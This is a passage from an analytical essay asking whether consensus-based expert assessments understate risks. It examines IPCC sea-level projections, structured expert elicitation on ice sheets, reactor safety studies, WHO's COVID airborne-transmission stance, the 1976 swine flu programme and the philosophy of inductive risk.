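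The new emissions scenarios could cause a misunderstanding like the one in 2007. The highest leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100. In 2021 the IPCC gave likely ranges for sea-level rise of 0.50 to 0.81 m for 3°C of warming and 0.58 to 0.92 m for 4°C. Interpolating between them puts the top of the range at about 0.84 m for 3.3°C, compared with the 1.01 m headline figure in 2021. If nothing else changed, the top of the headline range would fall by 17 centimetres even though scientists were no less worried about the ice.

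The warnings of 2 m and 5 m will not automatically carry over to the next summary either, because the IPCC calculated its low-confidence projections for only two scenarios, one with low emissions and one with very high emissions that modellers now consider implausible. To keep extreme sea-level rise in the summary, the IPCC will have to calculate new projections for a cooler set of scenarios.

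## What do ice-sheet experts say when each is asked separately?

If the need for agreement leads the IPCC to understate extreme outcomes, specialists who answer alone should give higher upper estimates than the IPCC does. Researchers have twice tested this with ice-sheet experts, using structured expert judgment. In this method, researchers question experts separately, test them on questions with known answers and combine their probabilities by a fixed rule. Both studies used the classical model, a version of the method that the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991.

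### How the classical model weights experts

Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every unknown quantity. These divide the possible outcomes into four bins, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The experts answer two sets of questions in this format. The target questions are the ones the researchers care about, such as how much ice Greenland will lose by 2100. The test questions come from the same field, but only the researchers know the answers. One was how much ice Iceland's nine main glaciers had gained or lost on average in 2009–10.

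The researchers then give each expert two scores, using formulas laid out by Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. The calibration score measures whether the true answers fell into the four bins in the right proportions. With 20 test questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The researchers add up, over the four bins,

T = 2 × Σ count × ln(count / expected count)

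and work out how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck (they use a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). That probability is the score. A score near 1 is excellent, and a score near 0 means the expert's ranges are almost certainly wrong.

Informativeness rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the researchers take an interval that covers every expert's figures and the true answer, with a 10% margin on each side, and calculate

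Σ bin's probability × ln(bin's probability / bin's share of the interval)

An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole interval scores zero for informativeness. An expert's final weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness, and experts whose calibration is below a chosen cutoff get no weight.

In this invented example, three experts answer 20 test questions. The careful expert's 5th-to-95th percentile ranges cover 40% of the interval, the overconfident expert's cover 20% and the vague expert's cover 80%.

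| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 93% |
| Overconfident | 3, 6, 7, 4 | 0.026 | 1.15 | 0.029 | 5% |
| Vague | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.037 | 0.009 | 2% |

The overconfident expert is twice as informative as the careful one. But seven true answers fell outside the overconfident expert's ranges, when only two should have, so the calibration score is very low. With a cutoff of 0.05, this expert would have no influence. The vague expert also loses weight, so nobody can gain influence by giving enormous ranges.

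Finally, the researchers take a weighted average of the experts' whole distributions. They don't average the percentiles, which can give a very different answer.

### The first panel

Bamber and Aspinall (2013) reported the first of the two studies in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*. They invited 26 leading experts in 2010. Fourteen responded, and 13 of those answered the same questions again in 2012. The experts estimated how fast Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would each be adding to sea level in 2100. They based their estimates on their own expectations of the climate, which together implied about 3.5°C of warming since pre-industrial times. The study had only four test questions, fewer than Bamber and Aspinall would have liked.

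The pooled answers put the ice sheets' combined contribution in 2100 at 5.4 mm a year, with a 95th percentile of 17.6 mm. To turn these rates into a total, Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the contribution would grow in a straight line from 0.9 mm a year in 2010. Over 91 years, counting both 2010 and 2100, the 95th percentile comes to

(0.9 + 17.6) / 2 × 91 ≈ 842 mm

or 84 cm. The median is 29 cm and the 5th percentile 10 cm.

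Bamber and Aspinall then added other researchers' estimates for glaciers and seawater expansion, which gave a total sea-level rise of 33 to 132 cm. The upper figure is the sum of three high values (84 + 16 + 32), so the chance of exceeding it is probably below 5%. Their central figure, for a medium emissions scenario, was 62 cm.

The experts could not tell whether the recent loss of ice was a long-term trend or natural variability. In 2012 their weighted answers put the chance of a long-term trend at about 50%.

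### A dispute over 84 centimetres

De Vries and van de Wal (2015) reanalysed the same answers in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* and got a much lower upper estimate. They objected that the pooled result concealed how widely the experts disagreed. For both parts of Antarctica, the pooled 95th percentile was far above what most of the panel had given, because a few experts with very high estimates also had high weights.

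De Vries and van de Wal also pointed out that nobody had asked the experts for the total rise by 2100. Bamber and Aspinall had to calculate it by fitting a curve to each ice sheet's three percentiles, then assuming how the ice sheets were correlated and how the rates would grow. The fitted curve needs a lowest possible value, which the experts had not given. By changing that value, de Vries and van de Wal could move the 95th percentile between about 70 and 120 cm.

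Their own method weighted every expert equally and reported the panel's middle answer at each percentile. This lowered the 95th percentile to 53 cm, with half of the experts' answers between 38 and 77 cm, but raised the median from 29 to 35 cm.

Cooke joined the original researchers in a reply, *A commentary on how to interpret expert judgment assessments* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016). They corrected the critique's mistaken assumption that the experts' ratings of their own expertise affected the weights. Their main objection was that the new method amounted to averaging percentiles.

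Suppose one expert's forecast is a bell curve centred on 20 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and another's is centred on 100 cm with a standard deviation of 20 cm. Their 95th percentiles are 28 and 133 cm, which average 81 cm. But a planner who trusts the two equally should put the chance of exceeding 81 cm at about 42%, because the second expert thinks it very likely. Averaging the distributions instead gives a 95th percentile of 126 cm. Across 33 studies that used test questions, Bamber and colleagues found that averaged percentiles were often badly calibrated, and a standard statistical test would have rejected them in 18 of the studies.

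In *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall*, De Vries and van de Wal (2016) accepted that "consensus distribution" was perhaps a poor name for their result. They added that only five of the 13 experts had carried any real weight, and that they could not reproduce the pooled figures from the published data.

The reply makes a good case against using 53 cm as the panel's 95th percentile. That figure is closer to a typical member's 95th percentile, and it gives little weight to the minority who saw a much larger risk. But the reply does little to show that the original figure of 84 cm is precise, and Bamber and colleagues acknowledged that other curves were possible. The panel's upper estimate is better described as somewhere between 70 and 120 cm than as 84 cm.

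### The 2018 workshops

The second study was larger and more careful. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer, Kopp and colleagues questioned 22 experts, 13 in Washington and nine near London, at two-day workshops.

This time there were 16 test questions. The target questions covered snowfall, surface runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea for each of the three ice sheets. The experts answered for two temperature paths, which levelled off in 2100 at 2°C and 5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Because the temperatures were fixed, the experts did not have to guess future emissions or how sensitive the climate is to them. They discussed the questions together but answered privately. On the second day they saw provisional pooled results and could revise their answers, but few did.

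The researchers dropped the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline. Eight experts passed the calibration cutoff of 0.01, six from the American workshop and two from the European one. Their pooled estimates of the ice sheets' contribution since 2000, in centimetres, were:

| Year | 2°C: median | 2°C: 5th–95th percentile | 5°C: median | 5°C: 5th–95th percentile |
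|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 | 1–27 | 12 | 1–38 |
| 2100 | 26 | 3–81 | 51 | 7–178 |
| 2200 | 72 | 5–231 | 130 | 5–750 |
| 2300 | 120 | 0–426 | 225 | 14–988 |

Bamber and colleagues combined these ice-sheet estimates with existing projections for ocean expansion, glaciers and water stored on land. With 2°C of warming, the median projected total sea-level rise by 2100 was 69 cm, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 36 to 126 cm. With 5°C, the median was 111 cm and the range was 62 to 238 cm. They concluded that planners should consider scenarios in which the sea rises more than 2 metres this century.

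Part of the upper tail comes from links between processes. For example, conditions that melt Greenland's surface unusually fast might also make its glaciers flow faster. The experts therefore had to estimate how likely one process was to exceed its 95th percentile if another did. For unrelated processes the answer is 5%, which means both will exceed their 95th percentiles one time in 400. An answer of 50% raises that to one time in 40.

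Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. In the 5°C case for 2300, for example, the 95th percentile would have been 823 cm if the three ice sheets were independent, but it was 966 cm with the links the experts described. (Neither figure includes the ice sheets' recent rate of loss, which the table adds.)

Six more years of research had left the experts less certain about the future but more certain about the past. Eighteen of the 22 now thought that external forcing explained most or all of the speed-up in Greenland's ice loss. They remained split over West Antarctica, where seven favoured natural variability, seven external forcing, and eight gave the two equal weight.

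### A larger survey without weights

A survey without workshops and test questions can reach many more people. For *Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300*, Horton, Khan and colleagues (2020) invited 817 researchers who had published at least six papers on sea level in five years. They received 106 usable replies, a response rate of 13%. People who declined mostly said they lacked expertise in projecting sea-level rise.

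For very high emissions, the pooled median for sea-level rise by 2100 was 0.93 m, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.45 to 1.65 m. For low emissions, the median was 0.45 m and the range 0.21 to 0.82 m. The pooled responses gave a 45% chance that sea level would rise by more than 0.98 m under very high emissions, compared with 42% in an earlier survey by the same group, published in 2014. That threshold is the top of the IPCC's 2013 likely range, on its original baseline. If the probability outside the likely range is split equally above and below it, the chance of exceeding 0.98 m is at most 17%.

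The upper tail is shorter than in the 2018 workshops, for at least two reasons. Only 13% of the respondents named ice sheets as their speciality. Horton and colleagues also pooled the answers with a statistical model that reduces the influence of outliers. One respondent gave a 17% chance of the sea rising 4.8 m or more by 2100, but the pooled distribution assigns almost no probability to such a rise.

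### The figures side by side

All the figures below are for total sea-level rise in metres. The IPCC's 2013 and 2021 figures measure the rise from the 1995–2014 average. To match them, the workshop totals, which start in 2000, are 2 cm lower here than in print, and the survey's figures are 3 cm lower. The 2007 projections are unchanged because they start earlier but also stop at 2095, and these differences roughly cancel. Bamber and Aspinall's figures, which are for less warming than the others, are also unchanged.

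| Source | Scenario | Median or central estimate | 17th–83rd percentile | 5th–95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC 2007 | A1FI | 0.43 (midpoint) | None | 0.26–0.59 (models only) |
| IPCC 2013 | RCP8.5 | 0.71 | 0.49–0.95 | None |
| IPCC 2021, medium confidence | SSP5-8.5 | 0.77 | 0.63–1.01 | Not compared |
| IPCC 2021, low confidence | SSP5-8.5 | 0.88 | 0.63–1.60 | Up to 2.3 |
| Bamber and Aspinall | About 3.5°C | 0.62 | None | 0.33–1.32 (direct sum) |
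| Bamber and colleagues | 5°C | 1.09 | 0.77–1.72 | 0.60–2.36 |
| Horton and colleagues | RCP8.5 | 0.90 | 0.60–1.29 | 0.42–1.62 |

At the 83rd percentile, the workshops' figure is 1.72 m and the IPCC's is 1.01 m, a gap of 0.71 m. The medians differ by 0.32 m. The workshops' most quotable figure, 2.36 m, is a 95th percentile. Comparing it with the IPCC's 1.01 m gives a gap of 1.35 m, but almost half of that comes from comparing different percentiles.

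Matching the scenarios changes the comparison much less, because the 5°C path averages 4.5°C of warming over the last two decades of the century, against a median of 4.3°C for RCP8.5. The experts' figures were still higher than the IPCC's main projections, and the gap widened toward the upper end of the range.

The workshops' upper figures are close to the IPCC's low-confidence projection. But the IPCC took the top of that projection's range for 2100 from the experts' judgments in this same study, so the match is not independent support.

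The 2007 figure of 0.59 m is already a 95th percentile, so the choice of percentile cannot explain why the experts' figure is so much higher. But the 2007 figure covers only the spread of the models, whereas the experts' figure is meant to cover everything they thought the ice might do.

### Few experts, and the same papers

Under the classical model, the result can depend on very few experts. In the 2018 study, the cutoff that produced the best combined score would have kept only two. The researchers chose a looser cutoff so that both workshops would be represented, which made the range somewhat wider. One heavily weighted expert had also misunderstood part of the questionnaire and counted all the ice that would cross into the sea, including ice that was already displacing seawater. The researchers corrected those answers with an ice-sheet model.

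However, the performance weighting doesn't seem to have raised the upper figures. Before the workshops, the same researchers ran a trial in which nine experts considered 3°C of warming by 2100. When the researchers treated the processes as unrelated, the 95th percentile for sea-level rise from the ice sheets was 112 cm with equal weights and 72 cm with performance weights. A reader who distrusts the weighting therefore has reason to expect a longer upper tail without it.

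A more serious problem is that the experts had read the same papers. Horton and colleagues asked their respondents which publications had influenced them most. For 2100, the most common answer was DeConto and Pollard's 2016 study of collapsing ice cliffs in Antarctica, followed by the IPCC's 2013 report. The workshops took place in early 2018, before DeConto's team cut its projection for this century by about two-thirds, and DeConto was on the Washington panel. Bamber and colleagues thought that studies like DeConto and Pollard's had probably contributed to the high estimates. If twenty experts all relied on the earlier projection, their agreement added little evidence for it.

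The cliffs probably explain only part of the panel's uncertainty. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, found that the most important processes behind it for this century were melting on Greenland's surface and the loss of the ice shelves that hold back Antarctic glaciers. A panel that met today might well give a lower 95th percentile, but it would still have reasons to put that figure far above the median.

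It is also unclear whether the test questions measure skill at long-range forecasting. An expert who gives honest ranges for last decade's glacier measurements knows the limits of their knowledge about the present, but that may not help them much in predicting how an ice sheet will behave in 2100, and nobody can check until then.

The skill appears to carry over from one test question to another. Performance weighting scored better than equal weighting in 44 of 45 early studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison used the method's own score and the same questions that had set the weights. Bamber and colleagues cite a tougher test on 62 studies, in which researchers set the weights with some of the questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weighting still scored better overall.

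Some form of testing is worthwhile, because fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the classical model were statistically accurate (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert elicitation*). But the tests can be unfair to good experts. If one unusually warm year affected several glaciers, a well-calibrated expert could get several related questions wrong at once. Calleo estimated that the 18 to 21 test questions in three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 questions in the invented example were equivalent to only 12 independent ones, the overconfident expert's weight would rise from 5% to about 21%.

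### Hidden risk, or a forced answer?

The 2018 experts knew about five years of research done after the IPCC wrote its 2013 report, which explains some of the difference between their answers and the report's. Comparing the report with the first panel avoids this problem, because that panel gave its final answers in 2012.

For the ice sheets alone under very high emissions, Bamber and colleagues put the IPCC's 2013 median at 19 cm and its likely range at 6 to 35 cm. The first panel's median was 29 cm, even though its members expected less warming. De Vries and van de Wal's reanalysis raised the panel's median to 35 cm, so the higher central estimate does not depend on the disputed weighting.

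The tail is another matter. The IPCC gave no 95th percentile for the ice sheets in this comparison, but if the upper half of its range followed a bell curve, the figure would be

19 + (35 − 19) × 1.645 / 0.954 ≈ 47 cm

This is well below the original study's 84 cm and only a little below the reanalysis's 53 cm, so the evidence that specialists saw a much longer tail than the IPCC in 2013 depends heavily on how one combines their answers.

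When the IPCC set the first study aside in 2013, its standards clearly kept a higher figure out of its projections. That decision is not evidence that anyone felt pressure to sound reassuring.

Critics of elicitation can reply that the experts had to give an answer. The classical model requires three numbers and has no option for "I don't know", so an expert with no idea can only give a very wide range. Once pooled, these ranges look like a measured probability of disaster. De Vries and van de Wal thought the panel's disagreement meant that "we do not know" was "not far from the truth". Many of the people who felt least able to answer the 2019 survey didn't take part, so their doubts are missing from the result.

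The lopsided ranges could reflect either a considered view of how ice sheets behave or ignorance about it. In the 5°C case for 2100, the 5th percentile was 44 cm below the median and the 95th percentile was 127 cm above it. The experts may have judged that extra snowfall can offset only so much ice loss, while an unstable ice sheet can lose a great deal. But an expert who knew only that ice sheets might become unstable, and had no idea how fast this could happen, would give a similar range.

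The experts' medians were above the IPCC's main projection in both ice-sheet studies and in the larger survey. These medians are harder to dismiss as forced answers, because uncertainty about the worst case is no reason to raise a central estimate. They suggest that the IPCC's projections were lower than the specialists' overall, and not just that its range was too narrow. They don't show that the specialists were right, and early measurements of ice loss fitted the IPCC's 2013 projections well.

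These studies also cannot show that writing by consensus lowered anyone's estimate, because the panels were not the IPCC's chapter teams, and the individual estimates of those teams' members have not been published.

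## Do other assessment bodies show the same pattern?

Experts in other fields also have to agree on what to tell governments about uncertain risks. If the need to agree leads experts to understate risks, these reports should understate them too. The best-known comparison is *Discerning Experts* (2019), a book by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes, Dale Jamieson and colleagues, which examines assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

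### Speaking with one voice

Oppenheimer and his co-authors concluded that scientists tend to underestimate how severe a threat is and how quickly it could develop. They found no fraud or manipulation, and thought that assessments generally gave a fair account of what the experts believed. They attributed the underestimation partly to "univocality", the felt need to speak with one voice. Scientists fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing, so they focus on what they can all accept.

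Three of the book's authors gave an example in *Scientific American* in which most experts think the answer to some question lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts 1 to 10, so that becomes the consensus. As with the IPCC's omissions, this makes the assessment milder only because the disputed values are at the high end.

Organisers can also make a group more uniform by choosing who joins it. Some ozone assessments left out leading researchers who had publicly called for action, because the organisers worried that readers would think the results biased. One of these researchers was F. Sherwood Rowland, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone chemistry.

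The book adds less independent evidence than its three cases suggest. Several of the same researchers had already published studies of the ice-sheet and ozone assessments, so only the acid rain case is new. The US government ran a national assessment of acid rain from 1980 to 1991, and the Reagan administration used the remaining uncertainty as a reason not to limit sulphur emissions. This shows that the scientists' fear was reasonable, but not that seeking agreement lowered anyone's estimate of the damage.

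### Narrow ranges without politics

Physics is a good place to look for overconfidence without political pressure, because no one has a political stake in the value of a physical constant. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2012, first published in 1986) examined how well physicists had judged their own errors. The blog Overcoming Bias reports that, of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% missed by more than their 98% intervals allowed, when only 2% should have. It also reports that in seven smaller sets, the share of misses ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

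These figures show roughly how much wider the ranges should have been. If errors follow a bell curve, a 98% interval should extend 2.33 standard deviations either side of the estimate. An interval that misses 14% of the time extends only 1.48, so the physicists needed ranges about

2.33 / 1.48 ≈ 1.6

times as wide. In the worst set, they needed ranges about four times as wide.

The closest thing in physics to an assessment is a recommended value, which a reviewer works out by weighing the existing measurements. In 1941 the American physicist Raymond Birge, working alone rather than on a committee, recommended 299,776 kilometres a second for the speed of light, give or take 4. The accepted value is now about 299,792, so Birge was off by four times his stated uncertainty.

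One likely cause is systematic error, a fault in the equipment or method that shifts every measurement the same way. Repeating the experiment makes the result look more precise without removing the fault. Experimenters may also search harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with the accepted figure.

### Reactor accidents

In the early 1970s, American nuclear regulators had too little data to calculate the risk of an accident from past accidents, because there had been almost none. They hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk from the failure rates of parts. His team drew "event trees", which follow what could happen after an initial failure, and "fault trees", which trace how a safety system could break down. They then combined the probabilities along each path.

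The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It described its accident probabilities as uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, which would make the range 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

After complaints from Congress, the Commission asked seven specialists with differing views on nuclear safety to review the study. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated". The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, because they had found mistakes in both directions. Rasmussen's team had not accounted for operators improvising during an accident, which made reactors look more dangerous, and had handled common-cause failures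 badly, which probably made reactors look safer.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several safety systems at once. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, and each fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in a million. But if one pump failure in 50 comes from something that disables both, such as a fire, both fail together about one time in 50,000. An analyst who overlooks the fire will underestimate the chance of a double failure by a factor of about 20, even with perfect data on each pump.

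In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the review and stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable. The nuclear industry's researchers agreed that the study's ranges were too narrow but disagreed about the direction of the error. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, written for the industry's research institute, Science Applications, Inc. judged that the study's average was most likely 12 times too pessimistic and its ranges 13 times too narrow.

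Two months after the Commission's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American plants had run for about 200 reactor-years by 1975, and with 50 or more operating, they would have reached roughly 400 by the time of the accident. At Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one core melt by then was about 2%, or about 10% at the pessimistic end of the range. If the industry's factor of 12 applied to core melts, the chance was about 1 in 600. One accident cannot establish a rate, but this one makes it hard to believe that Rasmussen had greatly exaggerated the danger.

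According to Wellock (2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*), the Atomic Energy Commission, which sponsored the study and regulated reactors until 1975, hoped it would "bury" an earlier report that had described a catastrophic accident without giving its probability. Officials assumed a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. Rasmussen's 1974 draft estimated that it was about 60 times more likely, and traced much of the risk to small leaks and human error. Those findings helped restore the study's reputation after Three Mile Island.

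The reassurance appeared instead in the Executive Summary, which compared the threat to life from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. The comparison counted only people who would die soon after an accident and left out later cancers. Lewis and colleagues thought the summary described the report poorly, and the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Most readers saw only the summary, which, like the IPCC's 2007 sea-level table, hid more of the uncertainty than the rest of the report did.

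The reviewers reached a consensus but recorded one member's dissent in a footnote. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could ever establish with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already shown.

### Is COVID-19 airborne?

The World Health Organization (WHO) both assesses scientific evidence and advises governments and the public on what to do. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it had to judge whether the virus spread mainly in droplets, which soon fall to the ground, or also in aerosols, tiny particles that can float for hours. Hand-washing and a metre or two of distance help against droplets, but ventilation and better masks are needed against aerosols.

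WHO changed its answer gradually:

| Date | WHO's position |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | COVID-19 is "NOT airborne" |
| 7 July 2020 | The evidence for airborne spread is emerging but "not definitive" |
| 9 July 2020 | Short-range aerosol spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out" |
| 30 April 2021 | Spread through aerosols is important (the word "airborne" does not appear) |
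| December 2021 | Airborne spread is important at both short and long range |

Jimenez, Marr and colleagues trace most of this sequence in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (2022). They add that WHO began promoting ventilation in November 2020 without explaining why a virus carried by droplets would require it.

The first statement was a social media post labelled as a fact check, and it expressed no uncertainty. WHO's technical brief the next day, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), made the milder claim that the virus spread "primarily" through droplets and contact. On 6 July, 238 scientists argued in an open letter that infected people release the virus in particles small enough to travel long distances. A day later WHO's technical lead for infection prevention, Benedetta Allegranzi, gave the "not definitive"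 answer, which KPBS (2020) reported.

WHO then published a new brief, which AIHA's *WHO Considers Potential of Airborne Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Indoor Settings* quotes. In it, WHO accepted that aerosols might have contributed to outbreaks in crowded rooms, but objected that droplets and contaminated surfaces could also explain them. That is true, but the same objection applies to the droplet explanation, since aerosols could explain the same outbreaks. WHO nevertheless kept droplets as its main explanation.

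WHO had thin evidence for favouring the droplet theory. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) examines an article in which members of WHO's expert group defended the theory. The article's direct evidence consisted of infections within one family, a hospital case with no virus in the air samples, and a flight on which nobody caught the disease. WHO also pointed out that most infections happened at close range. But aerosols are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so close-range infection does not favour droplets over aerosols.

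The choice of experts probably mattered more than any pressure on them to agree. According to Greenhalgh and colleagues, most members of the group were hospital doctors who specialised in infectious disease. No aerosol scientists helped write WHO's guideline or its commissioned review of airborne spread. Jimenez and colleagues also blame a doctrine dating from about 1910, when the American health official Charles Chapin argued that diseases hardly ever spread through the air. Doctors later accepted a few exceptions, such as tuberculosis, mainly where people caught the disease without sharing a room.

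Officials also had practical reasons for caution, since high-grade masks were scarce and they did not want to cause panic. Greenhalgh and Jimenez's group have long criticized WHO, and Greenhalgh worked on both papers, so their account of WHO's motives is partisan. The dates and public statements are much harder to dispute.

The disagreement was partly about terminology. Infection specialists had reserved "airborne" for a few diseases and defined a droplet as anything larger than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), though much larger particles can stay in the air. CIDRAP's *Global health groups propose new terminology for pathogens* describes a 2024 attempt to settle the matter. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024) dropped the size distinction and adopted the term "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of all sizes.

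WHO's error understated the risk, since it played down a route of infection. It was worse than the IPCC's omission in one respect, because the IPCC had said that faster ice flow could raise sea levels further, while WHO at first told people that airborne spread was misinformation. Japan's government avoided this mistake. It made no firm early statement about how the virus spread, but still took precautions against airborne infection.

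### The pandemic that never came

American health advisers overstated the risk of a flu pandemic in 1976. Early that year a flu virus related to one found in pigs infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government's vaccine advisers met in March, and two weeks later President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

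The virus did not spread beyond the base. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, which caused some 400 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, or about one for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials stopped the programme in December.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg investigated the decision for the US health department. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), found that the advisers had privately put the chance of a pandemic at anywhere from 2% to 20% but had not stated these figures at the time. David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control, sent the government a memo that called widespread swine flu a strong possibility and recommended one course of action.

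The advisers also presented a united view, but this time it made the danger look greater than most of them thought it was. A 10% chance of another pandemic like that of 1918 would still have justified making the vaccine. But the advisers mistakenly tied production to mass vaccination, when the government could have stored the vaccine and waited for signs that the virus was spreading.

The procedure was very different from the IPCC's. A small committee had days to decide, with no public drafts or outside review, and it presented its forecast together with a policy. The incentives were also different. If a pandemic had killed thousands while the government held back a vaccine, the health agencies would have been blamed, whereas an unnecessary programme seemed likely to cost only money. NASA had the opposite experience in 1992, when its warning about Arctic ozone damaged its reputation. The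 direction of experts' errors may be easier to predict from which mistake they expect to be blamed for than from whether they have to agree, but a handful of cases cannot establish that.

### Famous failures are a poor sample

People study these assessments because something went wrong with them. The US National Research Council alone has produced up to 200 assessments a year, and nobody has revisited most of them. If only one in 50 contained a serious error, that would be up to four a year, enough for a historian to find many underestimates and many false alarms over a few decades.

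Nobody appears to have drawn a systematic sample of assessments from different fields and compared their ranges with what happened. Henrion and Fischhoff came closest, because they counted the estimates that were right as well as those that were wrong. Their results are good evidence that experts state ranges that are too narrow, but they can't show whether experts lean toward reassurance, because the estimates were of physical constants, for which no value is more reassuring than another. To test for that, researchers would have to select every range that one body published in a given period, before knowing how any of them turned out, and then count how many outcomes fell beyond each end.

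## Should alarming conclusions need stronger evidence?

Brysse and colleagues believe that scientists ask for stronger evidence before accepting alarming conclusions than for other conclusions. Whether scientists are wrong to do so depends on how much evidence each kind of conclusion should need. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1950s under the name "inductive risk", the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

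### How sure is sure enough?

Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

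A warning can go wrong in two ways, as a false alarm or as a missed danger. Someone who wants to do the least harm on average should give a warning when the probability of the danger is above

harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed danger)

If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, the threshold for raising an alarm is a probability of 50%. Someone who waits for 95% is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed danger, perhaps without realising it. Scientists would call that standard conservative, but an engineer would call it reckless because it lets more dangers go unreported.

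Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that such judgments enter research long before anyone announces a result. Her main example is dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats given dioxin. Other pathologists later re-examined the same liver slides, first for the US Environmental Protection Agency and then at the paper industry's request, and each review counted a different number of tumours. The seven pathologists in the last review disagreed on how to classify the slides, so they took a majority vote and called the result a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review.

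A pathologist who classifies every doubtful growth as harmless risks weak regulation and more cancer, while one who classifies them all as cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. A regulator who sees only the totals cannot tell how the pathologists classified the doubtful growths.

### Leaving the decision to the reader

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who plans to give it to children needs to be surer of the result than a vet who plans to give it to pet monkeys, so no single verdict can suit both. Using the doctor's standard for everyone would make the vet throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the laboratory instead reports the probability that the batch is free of live virus, the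 doctor and the vet can each decide whether to use it.

This division of labour is attractive for the IPCC, whose readers have even less in common. It is also close to how IPCC authors see their job. Gundersen interviewed climate scientists who had written for the IPCC and reported in *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant* that they aim to keep moral and political values out of the knowledge they give policymakers.

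Jeffrey's approach works well when there is an agreed probability. Suppose a disaster would cost 50 units, and protection that costs 1 unit would prevent the whole loss:

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Lose 1 | Lose 1 |
| Don't protect | Lose 50 | Lose nothing |

If the disaster has probability p, the expected loss without protection is 50p. Protection costs 1, so it is worth buying when p is above 2%. The planner should therefore buy it if an assessment reports a 3.9% chance of disaster, which gives an expected loss of 1.95, but not if it reports a 1% chance, which gives an expected loss of 0.5.

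If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 30%, the panel's median is 1% and its average is 3.9%. An assessor who reports only one of these figures has in effect made the planner's decision.

If the true chance is 3.9%, going without protection loses an average of 0.95 units more than buying it would. If the true chance is 1%, buying protection wastes an average of only 0.5 units. Because the first mistake is larger, a planner who cannot tell which figure is right should buy protection if the higher one has more than about a one-in-three chance of being right.

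### When there is no agreed probability

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should just report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and that this hypothesis could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that this was one of the strongest objections to his view. He added that the most influential statisticians of the time thought that in many cases nobody could justify any number at all. The IPCC was in that position in 2007 when it assessed accelerating ice flow.

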